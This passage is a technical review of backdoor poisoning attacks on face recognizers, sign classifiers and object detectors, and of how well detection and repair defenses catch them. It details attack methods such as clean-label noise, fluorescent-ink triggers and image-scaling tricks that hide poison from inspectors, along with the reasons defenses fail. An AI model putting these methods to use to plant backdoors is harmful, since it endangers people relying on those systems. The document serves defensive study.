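The size and silhouette tests were less reliable than the clustering itself. A class of warning signs that was 30% poison split 29 to 71, but two clean digit classes split almost the same way, 30 to 70. The silhouette score of the warning signs was 0.09 with or without poison. Exclusionary reclassification separated the poisoned clusters, which all scored 0.13 or less, from the clean ones, which all scored at least 3.54. Chen and colleagues recommend it for that reason, although it requires training another model.

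"Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering" suggests that clustering works because a poisoned image still resembles its source class. A poisoned handwritten 6 labeled "7" has activations close to those of ordinary 6s, which the model has to distinguish from 7s anyway. The method also worked when the poisoned images came from three source classes at once.

### Results on face photographs

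Wenger and colleagues ran both methods on the training data of their backdoored face models. The table shows the average share of poisoned photographs that each method found, with the standard deviation across the ten target people.

| Trigger | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 44% (10 points) | 43% (26 points) |
| Sunglasses | 41% (7 points) | 47% (30 points) |
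| Tattoo, outline | 43% (6 points) | 54% (25 points) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 44% (7 points) | 48% (24 points) |
| White tape | 41% (8 points) | 41% (31 points) |
| Bandana | 45% (9 points) | 42% (17 points) |

Activation clustering also had a false positive rate of 58% to 74%, so it flagged clean photographs more often than poisoned ones. The paper gives no false positive rate for spectral signatures. When the researchers removed the photographs flagged by spectral signatures and retrained the model, the attack success rate fell by less than 2%.

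The rates for spectral signatures differ by only four percentage points between the best and worst objects, while Neural Cleanse ranged from 0% to 60% on the same objects and STRIP from 11% to 41%. If the trigger's appearance determined how well spectral signatures worked, the results for a large bandana and a thin tattoo would probably have differed more. The similarity suggests a cause common to all six experiments.

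### How much of the target class was poison

One common factor is the number of poisoned photographs. The poisoning rate of 25% refers to the whole training set, but all the poison goes into one class. Wenger and colleagues don't report the resulting poison share, which has to be calculated. For K classes with equal numbers of clean images and a poisoning rate p, it is

ε = K·p / (K·p + 1 − p)

With ten classes and a poisoning rate of 25%, about 77% of the photographs in the target class were poisoned (roughly 143 poisoned and 43 clean).

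The researchers chose the poisoned photographs at random, so a few may have been correctly labeled pictures of the target person wearing the object. Even if one in ten were, pictures of other people would still have made up 69% of the class.

This breaks both methods' assumption that poisoned images are the minority, whatever the trigger is. In the example with three clean images and ten poisoned ones, which has the same 77% poisoned share, the clean images got the highest scores. If activation clustering separated the images perfectly, the clean cluster would hold 23% of the class and the poisoned cluster 77%. A defender who flags the smaller cluster would remove every real photograph of Alice and keep every poisoned photograph of a colleague in sunglasses.

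Exclusionary reclassification could also fail here, even though it doesn't compare cluster sizes. Without the 43 clean photographs, the new model would learn "Alice" mainly from other people in sunglasses. It might then classify Alice's bare face as someone else, which would make her real photographs look mislabeled.

Lowering the poisoning rate within the range that Wenger and colleagues recommend to attackers wouldn't have fixed this. With ten equally sized classes, poisoned images still make up 64% of the target class at a 15% poisoning rate. They are a minority only when the rate is below 1/11, or about 9%.

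A test with a digital trigger on faces supports this explanation. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2024), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, trained models to recognize 12 people, with more than 2,600 images of each. The trigger was a pattern 30 pixels wide, pasted onto images 315 pixels wide. Activation clustering failed when the poison share reached 55%. On handwritten digits, its AUROC fell to zero once poison was the majority, meaning it ranked clean images as more suspicious than poisoned ones. So activation clustering would probably have failed in the face-accessory study even if the attacker had used a white square.

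### What a 41% detection rate can mean

Wenger and colleagues give no settings for either method. Spectral signatures needs an estimate of the amount of poison, which determines how many photographs it removes. The table shows how much the number removed affects the detection rate in a class of 43 clean and 143 poisoned photographs. The last three columns give the share of poison found when the poisoned photographs all score higher than the clean ones, when the order is random, and when the clean ones all score higher.

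| Photographs removed | Poisoned first | Random order | Clean first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 (15%) | 20% | 15% | 0% |
| 70 (38%) | 49% | 38% | 19% |
| 93 (50%) | 65% | 50% | 35% |
| 140 (75%) | 98% | 75% | 68% |

If the researchers entered the overall poisoning rate of 25% as their estimate, the program removed 1.5 times that share, or about 70 photographs from the class. It could then have found at most 49% of the poisoned photographs, and the observed detection rates of 41% to 45% would be better than chance. If it removed half the class, the same rates would be worse than chance. The published numbers therefore don't show whether the scores contained any information about the trigger.

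The small effect of retraining is also unsurprising. Detecting 41% to 45% of the poisoned photographs leaves about 80 in the training set. Even if the program removed no clean photographs, these would make up about 16% of the new training set, which is still enough for a successful attack. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, by contrast, the 57 remaining poisoned images were spread among about 50,000.

The false positive rates for activation clustering are also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't say which clean photographs they cover. If the method flagged only the smaller cluster in each class, it could flag at most half of each of the nine clean classes. Even if it also flagged every clean photograph in the target class, the rate over the whole training set would be at most 55%. The reported 58% to 74% must therefore come from a different flagging rule or a different set of photographs,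 perhaps only those in the target class. If they cover only the target class, rates this high are what we would expect if clean photographs were the minority there and fell mostly in the smaller, flagged cluster.

### Do real objects activate the same neurons as ordinary faces?

Wenger and colleagues instead blame the failure of activation clustering on the overlap between real objects and ordinary facial features. Their evidence is the correlation between activations for clean and triggered faces, which ranges from 0.33 to 0.86. They say that digital triggers lack this overlap, but they didn't measure any, so we can't tell whether these correlations are unusually high.

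The correlations appear to come from a single model with a sunglasses backdoor, so high values for the other five objects are expected. Sunglasses, the only trigger that model had learned, had the lowest correlation in both layers. Measuring each object in a model trained with that object as the trigger would be more informative and might well give lower values.

A method that looks for one direction can detect poisoned images even when the correlation is high, because a clear difference in a few neurons is enough. Tran and colleagues published figures that allow a rough estimate for a digital trigger. When they added planes with a single altered pixel to the "bird" class, the average representation moved by 6.19, and its length changed from 78.75 to 78.86. From these figures, the cosine similarity between the clean and poisoned averages would be about 0.75 if the class contained 500 poisoned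 images, and about 0.50 if it contained 250.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. It is only loosely comparable to correlation, which first subtracts each list's average. But the activations overlapped considerably in this case too, and spectral signatures still removed most of the poison.

Overlap could also come from how the face models were trained, rather than from the objects. Spectral signatures depends on training to amplify the trigger in the representation. Tran and colleagues trained their whole network on the poisoned data, whereas only the last two layers of the face models changed. That left few layers in which amplification could happen, so a pasted square might have been hard to detect for the same reason.

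Digital triggers can also overlap with clean features. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), an earlier survey by Guo, Tondi and Barni, a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 can leave clean and poisoned images poorly separated in the feature space. So Wenger and colleagues' explanation may be partly right, but it doesn't clearly distinguish physical triggers from digital ones.

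### Methods that don't rely on a clean majority

Recent work still assumes that poisoned images are a minority of their class. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines the two methods for medical images. To avoid false alarms in clean classes, it flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the class. In the face data, a perfect split would put the 43 clean photographs in the smaller cluster, and at 23% of the class they would fall under that limit. A stricter version also requires a spectral score in the top tenth of the class, but the clean photographs would again score highest.

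SCAn, the method introduced in *Demon in the Variant*, has a more detailed model of each class but the same weakness. It treats an image's representation as the sum of an identity, such as who is in the picture, and a variation that follows the same distribution in every class. It estimates that variation from clean images, then tests whether the images in a class fit one identity or two better. In tests by Guo, Tondi and Barni, SCAn treated the smaller group as the poison and failed on faces at a poison share of 55%, as activation clustering did. It failed even though its model seems well suited to faces, where pose and lighting vary for everyone.

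Cluster Impurity, a method from 2019, blurs the images in each cluster and checks whether the model's predictions change. If blurring disables the trigger, the prediction for a poisoned photograph of Bob changes from "Alice" back to "Bob". Because this test doesn't depend on cluster size, it can work even when most of the class is poisoned, but only if the trigger doesn't survive blurring. The bandana and the sunglasses still worked as triggers under heavy blur, so Cluster Impurity would probably miss them.

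Beatrix multiplies pairs of activations to measure how strongly neurons respond together, then compares each image's results with statistics from a small set of clean images. Because it tests each image separately, it doesn't need most of the images being tested to be clean. It performed poorly when representations had more than 9,000 values.

Guo, Tondi and Barni propose CCA-UD, which tests directly whether a cluster carries a trigger. It reduces each representation to two numbers and groups the images with DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and decides for itself how many clusters there are. For each cluster, it then computes

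β = (average representation of the cluster) − (average representation of clean images from that class)

β should be small for a cluster of real Alice photographs, but for the colleagues in sunglasses it should contain whatever the model has learned about the sunglasses. The program adds β to the representations of clean images from all the other classes and passes the results through the rest of the network. If enough of the predictions change to "Alice", the program flags the cluster. The size of the cluster doesn't affect this test, because the comparison uses a separate set of clean images.

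The table shows results on faces with the pasted pattern, averaged over poisoning rates from 5% to 55%. The defenses' thresholds were chosen to give a false positive rate of about 5% on clean data.

| Method | Poisoned images found | Clean target-class images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 80.0% | 10.0% |
| Beatrix | 96.1% | 5.3% |
| CCA-UD | 98.8% | 0.0% |

All the triggers in that study were digital, and no poison share was as high as 77%. One of its attacks, a warp, is still relevant to physical triggers because it changes each image differently. On CIFAR-10, CCA-UD had an AUROC of about 1 against this attack. Activation clustering also did well, as long as the poison share was fairly large but below one half. A trigger can therefore change from image to image and still leave a common trace in the activations.

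Whether a worn object leaves such a trace is an open question. Averaging over a cluster could help by smoothing out differences in pose and lighting. But with Guo, Tondi and Barni's settings, DBSCAN needs at least 20 images close together to start a cluster, and it treats isolated images as poison. That could cause many false alarms in a class with only 43 varied photographs of the real person. Unlike activation clustering, CCA-UD also needs additional clean images of everyone the model recognizes.

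### A fairer test

Without taking any new photographs, someone with the face models could compute the AUROC of the spectral scores within the target class, which doesn't depend on how many images the method removes. A value well below 0.5 would mean that the network had separated poisoned from clean images but the method had ranked the clean ones as more suspicious. A value near 0.5 would mean that the scores contained little information about the trigger, as the explanation based on shared features predicts. Repeating the calculation on the models trained with a white square would show whether using real objects as triggers made any difference.

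Testing the methods under their own assumptions would require a larger target class. With 43 clean photographs, a poison share of 25% means at most 14 poisoned ones. The poisoning rate would then be about 3%, and the attack might not work. Keeping all 143 poisoned photographs would require 429 clean photographs of the target person. The earlier experiment with 65 public figures could be suitable if one of them had that many pictures. Wenger and colleagues also trained models with up to 500 classes, in which the sunglasses and bandana still succeeded more than 95% of the time. However, the poison share depends on how many clean photographs the target class has, so adding classes doesn't help by itself.

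The researcher would then train three sets of models on the same people with the same number of poisoned pictures: one with real sunglasses, one with pasted sunglasses and one with a pasted square. Retraining more of the network would allow it to amplify the trigger. If both methods found the square and the pasted sunglasses but missed the real ones, the likely cause would be variation between photographs. If they found only the square, the cause would more likely be the sunglasses' appearance or their position on the face.

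## Later tests with photographed and filmed triggers

The face-accessory experiment used ten people, a poisoning rate of 25% and four defenses from 2018 and 2019. Later studies used other objects, far fewer poisoned images and newer defenses, including some that repair a backdoored model instead of detecting the backdoor. Many defenses failed in these studies too, but often for reasons largely unrelated to capturing the trigger on camera. In some tests, the defense never received a photograph of the trigger.

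### Thirty poisoned photographs with correct labels

A photograph of Bob labeled "Alice" looks wrong to anyone who checks the training data. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, Dao, Doan and Wong (2026) avoid this by poisoning real photographs of Alice and keeping their correct labels. The attacker adds faint noise to these photographs, computed so that training on them has much the same effect as training on mislabeled photographs of Bob in sunglasses. No poisoned image shows Bob or his sunglasses. When Bob later wears the real sunglasses, the model identifies him as Alice.

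The researchers photographed ten volunteers with seven objects, which gave 9,790 pictures with a trigger and 3,344 without. They then added pictures of 90 public figures, for a total of 12,675 clean photographs of 100 people. A second dataset has 14,081 clean pictures of 46 animal species and 1,406 pictures of cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book. The attacks used four of the ten objects in the two datasets.

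The table gives attack success rates on real photographs of each object, after retraining the whole network. The first attack is one of three versions of the method with correct labels. The other two attacks in the table use wrong labels and are included for comparison. One uses photographs of the real object, and the other uses pictures with a digital image of the object pasted in.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Correct labels, added noise | Wrong labels, real object | Wrong labels, pasted object |
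|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 30 | 0.29% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 17.3% |
| Fake beard | 26 | 0.26% | 100% | 100% | 59.5% |
| Tennis ball | 27 | 0.23% | 75.3% | 73.0% | 26.6% |
| Phone | 30 | 0.24% | 61.5% | 56.4% | 1.2% |

Wenger and colleagues had said that an attacker needs a poisoning rate of 15% to 25%. Here 30 mislabeled photographs in a training set of about 10,000 were enough, though the task was easier in that the sunglasses had to work for only one person. The test photographs also included the 30 the attacker had used, but these can't explain the 99.5% success rate. There were about 140 photographs per person and object, so even if the model gave the target label to all 30, it must also have given it to about 99% of the others.

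The last column gives reason for caution about defense tests that use pasted objects. In the 2021 experiment, models trained on pasted sunglasses responded to real ones about as reliably as to pasted ones, but in this study they mostly didn't. One difference is that Wenger and colleagues retrained only the last two layers. When Dao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, the success rate of the pasted sunglasses rose from 17% to 73%. A model trained on pasted sunglasses may therefore contain a different backdoor from one trained on photographs of the same pair, and a defense that detects the first may not detect the second.

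### What fifteen defenses were looking for

Dao and colleagues tested 15 defenses from four families against the attack with correct labels and report that most failed, with three partial exceptions. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE, a later method that also searches the training data, found some poisoned images but often flagged many clean ones. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which repairs a model by training it to imitate a second model tuned on clean images, was fairly effective. The conference paper describes these results without giving the rates, which are in an appendix of its extended version.

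Spectral signatures found some poisoned images here, which fits the explanation in the previous section. Poisoned images made up 10% of the target class, compared with about 77% in the 2021 experiment, so the method's assumption of a clean majority held. But the method detected the noise in the attacker's files. A photograph of Alice with added noise is a digitally altered image, regardless of what Bob later wears, so the result doesn't show whether the method could find photographs of people in sunglasses.

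Some of the false positives are inherent to spectral signatures, because the method removes images from every class. With a correct estimate of 10% poison, it would discard 15% of each class, or about 1,500 of the roughly 10,000 training photographs, to catch at most 30 poisoned ones.

Model scanners and run-time filters do have to handle the real sunglasses, but this backdoor works for only one source person. Neural Cleanse and STRIP have trouble detecting backdoors limited to certain source classes even when the trigger is digital, so the low detection rates can't be attributed to the sunglasses being real.

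The comparison attack with mislabeled photographs would test the training-data methods better. Its 30 poisoned pictures show the real object and make up only about 9% of the target class. The attack works even when the whole network is retrained, and that retraining could amplify the trigger in the activations. The attack therefore meets nearly all the conditions that the 2021 data lacked. Running spectral signatures and activation clustering on this model and on the one trained with pasted sunglasses would show whether photographing the object makes the poison harder to find.

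### Fluorescent ink under an ultraviolet lamp

The 2025 attack FIGhost used fluorescent ink on traffic signs. *FRBAT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea and tests it against seven defenses. The ink is transparent in ordinary light and glows green when someone points an ultraviolet lamp at the sign, so a person who inspects the sign beforehand does not see the ink.

The attack works on real signs. In daylight it succeeded at least 90% of the time from one and two meters away, but at three meters the pattern was no longer clearly visible. At night it worked from four meters away, with success rates between 50% and 100% depending on the viewing angle. In a one-minute video, the model's answer changed when the lamp lit the ink and changed back when the lamp went off.

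The defense tests, however, evidently used a digital trigger designed to keep working when photographed, not pictures of the painted sign. Wu and colleagues trained their models on pictures into which a program had inserted a green four-sided patch, at a poisoning rate of 5%. The attack success rates they list for "no defense" match those from their digital experiments to two decimal places.

Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor on all three datasets, which contain German, Belgian and Chinese signs. The patch's size is unlikely to be the reason, because it covers 5% of the picture, and Neural Cleanse could find a white square covering up to 19% in its inventors' tests on traffic signs. The patch is also only 20% opaque, so its total size as a mask would be about 0.2 × 5%, or 1% of the picture.

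Two other features of the trigger could explain the miss. The patches vary in shape and position, and their pixels take random shades of green, so no single mask and pattern describes them all. The trigger is also slightly too weak for Neural Cleanse, which looks for a pattern that works on more than 99% of clean images, while the patch works on 94.5% to 97.5%. Wu and colleagues didn't separate these effects. A model trained on one fixed patch of the same size and opacity would show how much the variation matters.

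The other six defenses are meant to repair the model. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of clean images, left the attack success rate above 85% on every dataset. The table shows the attack success rate after repair with four more elaborate methods, with accuracy on clean images in brackets.

| Repair method | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|
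| None | 94.5% (93.2%) | 95.3% (97.0%) | 97.5% (65.8%) |
| MCR | 94.4% (92.1%) | 96.7% (96.6%) | 98.9% (63.5%) |
| NAD | 89.4% (94.7%) | 91.2% (97.1%) | 98.6% (63.7%) |
| I-BAU | 12.1% (94.5%) | 82.0% (94.2%) | 85.7% (43.7%) |
| FT-SAM | 0.5% (95.5%) | 93.9% (95.1%) | 76.7% (59.7%) |

MCR searches for a better model along a path between two sets of parameters. I-BAU repeatedly searches for a perturbation that makes the model misclassify many clean images, then trains the model to resist it. FT-SAM fine-tunes the model toward parameters that keep the error low even when changed slightly.

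FT-SAM almost completely removed the backdoor from the model for German signs but hardly affected the backdoor in the model for Belgian signs. Fine-pruning, which deletes neurons that clean images hardly activate, had little effect on the German backdoor, but deleting more than 100 neurons considerably weakened the backdoors in the other two models. All three models had the same kind of trigger, so the difference must come from the data or the training. If a defense's results can vary this much between collections of traffic signs, a single collection of ten faces is weak evidence of which defenses fail on physical triggers.

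### Repairing a model without finding the trigger

PGBD, a repair method published in 2025, did better against face-accessory triggers. Amula, Samavedam and colleagues describe it in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*. The method fine-tunes the backdoored model on a small set of clean images, with an extra penalty that discourages the model from moving images toward the target class. It requires knowing the target class but not the trigger.

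The program first runs the clean images through the model and records their activations at the last convolutional layer. For each class it computes a prototype, roughly the average activation of that class's images. If Alice is the target, with prototype Pₜ, and Bob's prototype is P_c, the direction from Bob to Alice is

V_c = Pₜ − P_c

For a clean picture x of Bob with activations f(x), the program then computes

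Lₚ = ‖f(x) − P_c‖²

Lₛ = cosine similarity of ∇Lₚ and V_c

The gradient ∇Lₚ is the direction in which Lₚ grows fastest. With respect to the activations, it equals 2·(f(x) − P_c), so it points from the typical picture of Bob toward this one. Lₛ therefore measures how closely the difference between this picture and a typical Bob lines up with the direction of Alice. It is 1 if the difference points straight at Alice's prototype, 0 if it is at a right angle to that direction, and −1 if it points directly away.

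Fine-tuning minimizes

L = Lₒ + λ·Lₛ

Here Lₒ is the ordinary classification error, and λ is 10 in most of the experiments.

In an invented example with only two activations, Bob's prototype is at (0, 0) and Alice's is at (4, 0). A picture of Bob at (1, 1) has an Lₛ of 0.71. If training moves the picture to (−1, 1), Lₛ falls to −0.71 and the total loss drops by about 14, even though the picture is still the same distance from Bob's prototype.

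None of the clean pictures contains the trigger. The method assumes that sunglasses on Bob push his activations in roughly the same direction as V_c, so that weakening the features that push clean pictures that way also weakens the backdoor. Amula and colleagues checked this by comparing V_c with the shift that triggers cause, and the two were closely aligned in the later layers. But they used a different network design for this check than for faces.

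This assumption is much weaker than the one behind Neural Cleanse. It allows two photographs of sunglasses to have entirely different pixels and fairly different activations, as long as the sunglasses in both move the model's representation toward "Alice". Any backdoor that makes the model answer "Alice" must do this at some layer.

### The results on faces

Amula and colleagues made their own face dataset because earlier researchers hadn't released theirs. They started with 5,559 photographs of 180 celebrities and selected ten people for each trigger. The sunglasses in the photographs are real, and they vary more than the single pair in the 2021 experiment because the celebrities wore their own. The tattoos and masks were added digitally with Snapchat filters, one for all the tattoos and several for the masks. The paper gives poisoning rates for its other datasets, but its main text gives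 none for the faces.

The cells again show the attack success rate after each repair, with clean accuracy in brackets. MCL is a repair method that first reconstructs a trigger.

| Repair method | Sunglasses (photographed) | Tattoo (filter) | Masks (filters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% (93.3%) | 72.1% (78.4%) | 99.7% (69.2%) |
| Fine-tuning | 74.5% (98.3%) | 31.9% (92.3%) | 21.1% (73.1%) |
| NAD | 40.4% (70.4%) | 18.5% (84.6%) | 0.0% (28.1%) |
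| I-BAU | 82.9% (90.5%) | 23.6% (82.9%) | 59.0% (72.7%) |
| FT-SAM | 26.0% (89.4%) | 9.2% (92.3%) | 48.2% (75.9%) |
| MCL | 38.1% (33.3%) | 2.4% (40.4%) | 9.6% (21.1%) |
| PGBD | 5.0% (71.7%) | 2.4% (86.5%) | 3.3% (63.5%) |

PGBD was the only method that reduced the success rate of all three attacks to 5% or less, including the one triggered by real sunglasses. So at least one defense can work against a backdoor trained on a varied, photographed object.

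In the sunglasses model, the case that matters most here, PGBD lowered clean accuracy from 93% to 72%, so the door would fail to recognize more than a quarter of the people with bare faces. FT-SAM kept accuracy at 89%, but the sunglasses still worked as a trigger about one time in four. The better choice depends on whether the owner worries more about an intruder or about employees stuck outside. The percentages for PGBD would fit a test set of 60 clean photographs, of which the model recognized 56 before the repair and 43 after it. The loss is too large to be due to sampling alone, but its exact size is uncertain.

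The paper's summary score obscures some of this. It averages the share of clean accuracy a method keeps and the share of the attack success rate it removes. PGBD scores 0.86 on the sunglasses, but leaving the model unchanged already scores 0.5. Random guessing among the ten people also scores 0.5, because it removes most of the attack along with most of the accuracy.

The starting models were also fairly poor. Before any repair, the sunglasses trigger worked 86% of the time, compared with 94% to 100% in the 2021 experiment. The tattoo model recognized only 78% of clean faces. Simple fine-tuning raised that accuracy to 92% and cut the attack's success rate by more than half, so the original model may have been undertrained. A well-trained model with a stronger backdoor could be harder to repair.

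### Does variation make a backdoor harder to repair?

Amula and colleagues observe that earlier methods struggled with triggers that varied, such as the sunglasses and masks, and did better on the tattoo, which came from a single filter. This observation is directly relevant to whether variation between photographs causes defenses to fail.

I-BAU fits the pattern well. Much like Neural Cleanse, it looks for one disturbance that works on many images. It cut the tattoo's success rate by about two thirds, the masks' by about two fifths, and the sunglasses' by only three percentage points. FT-SAM also worked best against the tattoo. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't fit the pattern, because it reduced the masks' success rate far more than the tattoo's.

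The comparison has other weaknesses. Masks cover much more of the face than a tattoo does, so trigger size changes along with variation. Only the sunglasses were photographed, and each trigger has its own selection of ten people. Using one mask filter in one model and several in another, on the same faces, would isolate the effect of variation. This would require no new photographs because the filters are digital.

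Some further evidence comes from a variant of PGBD that replaces V_c with the direction in which a reconstructed trigger moves the clean images. The variant reduced the attack success rate to 0.9% for sunglasses but only to 57% for masks, which the paper attributes to the reconstruction. The standard method, which ignores the trigger's appearance, had reduced the rate for masks to 3%.

### Finding the target class

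PGBD still needs to know whom the attacker wants to impersonate, and it uses Neural Cleanse to predict this. Predicting the target is easier than flagging a model as backdoored, which Neural Cleanse did for only 10 of the 60 face models in the 2021 experiment. For a correct prediction, Alice's mask only has to be the smallest of the ten masks, while flagging the model requires a mask to be abnormally small. Amula and colleagues say that these predictions are reliable. Wenger and colleagues don't report how often the true target had the smallest mask, so their results don't show whether this is true for worn objects.

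A defender can avoid the problem with another variant, which treats each class as the target in turn. It reduced the attack success rate to 1.7% for the sunglasses, 3.8% for the tattoo and 0.4% for the masks. Clean accuracy was 63% for the sunglasses model and 54% for the mask model, both about nine points lower than with the standard method, so protecting every class evidently reduces accuracy more than protecting one. The variant also takes longer when there are many classes, because it spends at least one round of training on each.

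Neither version detects whether a model has a backdoor. A company with no other way to detect physical backdoors would have to repair every model it buys, and the clean ones might lose accuracy too.

NAD's results varied between studies, so findings about any of these repairs may not generalize. Dao and colleagues found NAD effective against their attack with correct labels. On the real sunglasses, it halved the attack success rate but also lowered accuracy by 23 points, and on the fluorescent patch it had almost no effect. The studies used different networks, data and poisoning rates, so the trigger may not explain these differences.

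### A T-shirt hidden in the training images

An attacker can make an object detector overlook anyone wearing the T-shirt from *Dangerous Cloaking* by deleting the wearers' boxes from the annotations. An inspector who compares the pictures with the annotations would notice the missing boxes. In later work on the same kind of trigger, Ma and colleagues hide the poisoned picture inside a harmless one, so that the annotations look correct.

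The method works because training programs usually shrink images to a fixed size. Suppose a program shrinks a picture from 1,600 pixels wide to 400 by keeping every fourth pixel in each direction. It then uses only one sixteenth of the pixels, at positions the attacker can predict. The attacker writes a small picture of someone in the T-shirt into those positions and leaves the rest of the large picture almost unchanged. The inspector sees the large picture with correct annotations, but the detector trains on the small one, for which those annotations are wrong. Other shrinking methods blend neighboring pixels, but some still give most of the weight to a few predictable positions.

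Ma and colleagues tested several checks for this kind of tampering on 34 tampered and 34 clean training images. One family of checks accepted all 34 tampered images, so its true detection rate is unlikely to be much above 8%. The other checks made large errors.

A simple change to the training program did stop the poisoning. The program resized each image to a random intermediate size before shrinking it to the final one. In the example, it might first reduce the picture to a width of 1,130 pixels and then to 400. If columns are numbered from zero and positions are rounded down, direct shrinking takes the pixels in columns 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on from the original, while resizing in two steps takes columns 0, 2, 7, 11 and so on. Most of the attacker's pixels drop out, and the detector trains on something close to the picture the inspector saw. The attacker can't adjust the pixel positions in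 advance because the program picks a new intermediate size at random.

This defense alters only the image file, so it doesn't help if an attacker supplies ordinary photographs of people wearing the T-shirt, with their bounding boxes deleted. The shirt is still there after any amount of resizing, and the detector can learn the backdoor as before. The defense also doesn't help a detector that already has the backdoor, because a physical trigger has to work at different sizes.

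The failed checks are equally uninformative about physical triggers. They tested for signs of a hidden picture, and an attacker could hide a white square in the same way. As in the tests with noise on Alice's photographs, the difficulty came from how the attacker delivered the poison.

### How often defense papers use real objects

Studies that test defenses on photographs of real objects remain uncommon. Abad and colleagues found in their 2025 review that most evaluations use simple, visible patches. Newer defenses with high published detection rates have therefore usually not been tested on worn objects, so their results can't show whether the 2021 finding still holds.

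Defenses are hard to test on physical triggers partly because face data is difficult to collect. Dao and colleagues needed a month, ethics approval and ten volunteers to collect theirs, and Amula and colleagues used filters for two of their three triggers. Photographs of animals raise fewer privacy problems, and Dao and colleagues have released theirs. The tennis balls, phones and books in these photographs vary in size and position, and appear next to a cat instead of on a face. Anyone with a new defense could test it on these photographs, then paste a fixed image of a tennis ball into the clean ones for the digital comparison that the 2021 experiment lacked.

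## Scanning object detectors before they are used

A carmaker that buys a finished pedestrian detector can check images while the car is driving, as *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes. Finding a backdoor before selling the car would be safer.

Much of the research on scanning object detectors comes from TrojAI, a program that IARPA announced in 2019, started in 2020 and extended in 2022 to cover removing backdoors. Teams received example models, were told which ones had backdoors, and then submitted software that ran on hidden test models. Rounds 10 and 13 used object detectors.

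Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's parameters without running the model on any image. It is fast, but it worked best on small models and when the defender had similar models for reference. Trigger inversion takes much more computing time, but they consider it arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as models grew.

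### Thousands of boxes instead of one label

Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that gives every image the same label, but a detector labels many boxes within an image. SSD, for example, produces 8,732 boxes for a picture 300 pixels wide. It then deletes those that have too little confidence or duplicate a better box, which leaves about eight per image on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. Because this filtering either keeps a box or deletes it, a slight change to the pattern usually has no visible effect on the final boxes, so the search can't use them to determine which changes help. A scanner therefore has to work with the thousands of boxes that exist before filtering.

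A scanner also has to find out which objects the backdoor affects. With 80 classes, there are 80 · 79 = 6,320 pairs of a victim class and a target class. The trigger's position may matter too, and a 300-by-300-pixel image contains about two billion rectangles that the trigger could occupy.

An attack that makes objects vanish has no target class in the usual sense, so scanners treat the background as another class. A vanished pedestrian is then a pedestrian relabeled "background", and a phantom pedestrian is background relabeled "pedestrian". An attack that shifts a bounding box involves both changes.

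Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) adapted Neural Cleanse to TrojAI's object detectors in *ODSCAN*. The adapted method took an average of 50 hours per model, while round 10 of TrojAI allowed ten minutes. It caught only 35% of the backdoored models and flagged 20% of the clean ones.

### Django: giving the right boxes more weight

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Django*, found that averaging the error over all boxes near an object can also mislead the search for a trigger. In one backdoored model, 84 boxes surrounded the victim object, but the attacker's own trigger changed only about ten of them.

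As an invented example, suppose the trigger raises the target class's probability to 0.9 in ten boxes and leaves it at 0.00001 in the other 74. The average of −log p, the usual classification error, is then about 10.2, which is high enough to make a working trigger look like a failure.

The opposite can happen with attacks that make objects disappear. In another model, 85% of the boxes around the object already had a high probability of being background without the trigger. If that probability is 0.99 for these boxes and 0.5 for the rest, the average error is only 0.11. But the detector may still report the object, since it needs only one remaining box to do so.

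Django therefore gives each box its own weight. For a box with overlap o with the true object and probability p for the target class, the error is

−o · φ(pᵞ; μ, σ) · log p

Here φ is the normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and γ is a fixed exponent. At first the curve is so wide that the boxes get similar weights. As the search continues, the program moves and narrows the curve to favor boxes that are close to changing their label. Boxes that have already changed lose weight.

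To save time, Django first runs clean images through the model and looks for classes that appear unusually often among the five most likely labels for another class's boxes. On COCO, this reduced the 6,320 class pairs to about 93 on average, and the remaining pairs included the true one for more than 88% of the backdoored models.

Shen and colleagues tested their scanner on 168 TrojAI models, about half of them backdoored, and report a mean AUROC of 0.913. Scanners built for classifiers and adapted to object detectors averaged about 0.59. The attacks either relabeled objects or made them disappear, and all the triggers were polygons. Shen and colleagues limited their scope to such fixed shapes and left more complex triggers to future work.

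### How ODSCAN searches for a trigger

ODSCAN, by much the same team, also scans for backdoors that make the detector report phantom objects or shift bounding boxes. The defender needs full access to the model and usually about 20 clean images per class.

ODSCAN first narrows down the class pairs. It pastes random patches on or near clean objects of each class, records the scores the model then gives to every other class, and keeps the five pairs with the highest average scores. The idea is that poisoning has brought the victim and target classes closer together, so even a random patch may push an object part of the way toward the target.

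For each of these pairs, the second step reconstructs a trigger inside a small square, usually 5% to 10% of the image's width. As in Neural Cleanse, a mask and a pattern describe the trigger, but ODSCAN adds a second mask in the shape of a polygon. Each side of the polygon lies on a line. For a pixel with position v relative to that line, the mask value is

H(v) = tanh(γ · v) / 2 + 0.5

With γ set to 10, a pixel at v = 0.1 gets a value of 0.88, and one at v = −0.1 gets 0.12, so the edge is steep but smooth enough to optimize. Multiplying the values for four lines gives a polygon described by eight numbers. The program adjusts these numbers together with the colors.

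The polygon matters because an attacker can train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger. In one TrojAI model, the trigger was a gray triangle. Cheng and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse the triangle's position and size, along with the target class, but the pattern it reconstructed still rarely worked. ODSCAN recovered a similar triangle that worked on every test image.

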